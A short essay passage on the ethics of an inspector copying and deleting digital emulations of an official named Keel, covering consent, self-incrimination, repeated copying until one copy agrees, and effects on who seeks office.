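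The copy remembers signing the consent form. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, as a person today is responsible for what she did years ago. Keel is more like a copy made this morning than like herself at twenty, so perhaps her signature binds the copy too. But if Keel signed expecting to go home that evening, she didn't really consider the copy's position. To be honest with her, the form should state that she might wake up as the copy the inspector is going to delete.

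A government that relied on this signature would face a self-incrimination problem, because it shouldn't be able to treat the copy as Keel to get consent and as someone else to get evidence. If the copy is the same person as Keel, Keel's consent may cover her, but what she reveals is also Keel's testimony. If she is a different person, the government can treat her as a witness against Keel, but it needs her own consent.

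If the inspector asks each copy for her consent when she wakes up, he can keep making copies until one agrees. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, depending on small differences in how he asks. If he deletes each one who refuses and starts again, he has about a 90 percent chance of getting a yes within 22 attempts (1 − 0.9²²). Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, particularly when somebody has engineered the consent or when one unusually compliant individual makes many copies. At the very least, the first refusal should be final, and the law should limit how many copies an inspector can make and what he can do to them.

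The requirement could also affect who takes office. Some people would willingly let an inspector create and delete a thousand copies of them, while others would be horrified. The willing ones might be public-spirited, or they might care little about what happens to a mind once it has served its purpose, which would be worrying in someone who holds power over others. Nobody has evidence on which attitude is more common.

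The commission could inspect Keel herself instead of copies of her, and let her stop whenever she liked. She would then remember the questions, and the inspector couldn't put her through a hundred staged election defeats. He might still find a plan to ignore the election, but he would learn much less about what she would do if she lost.
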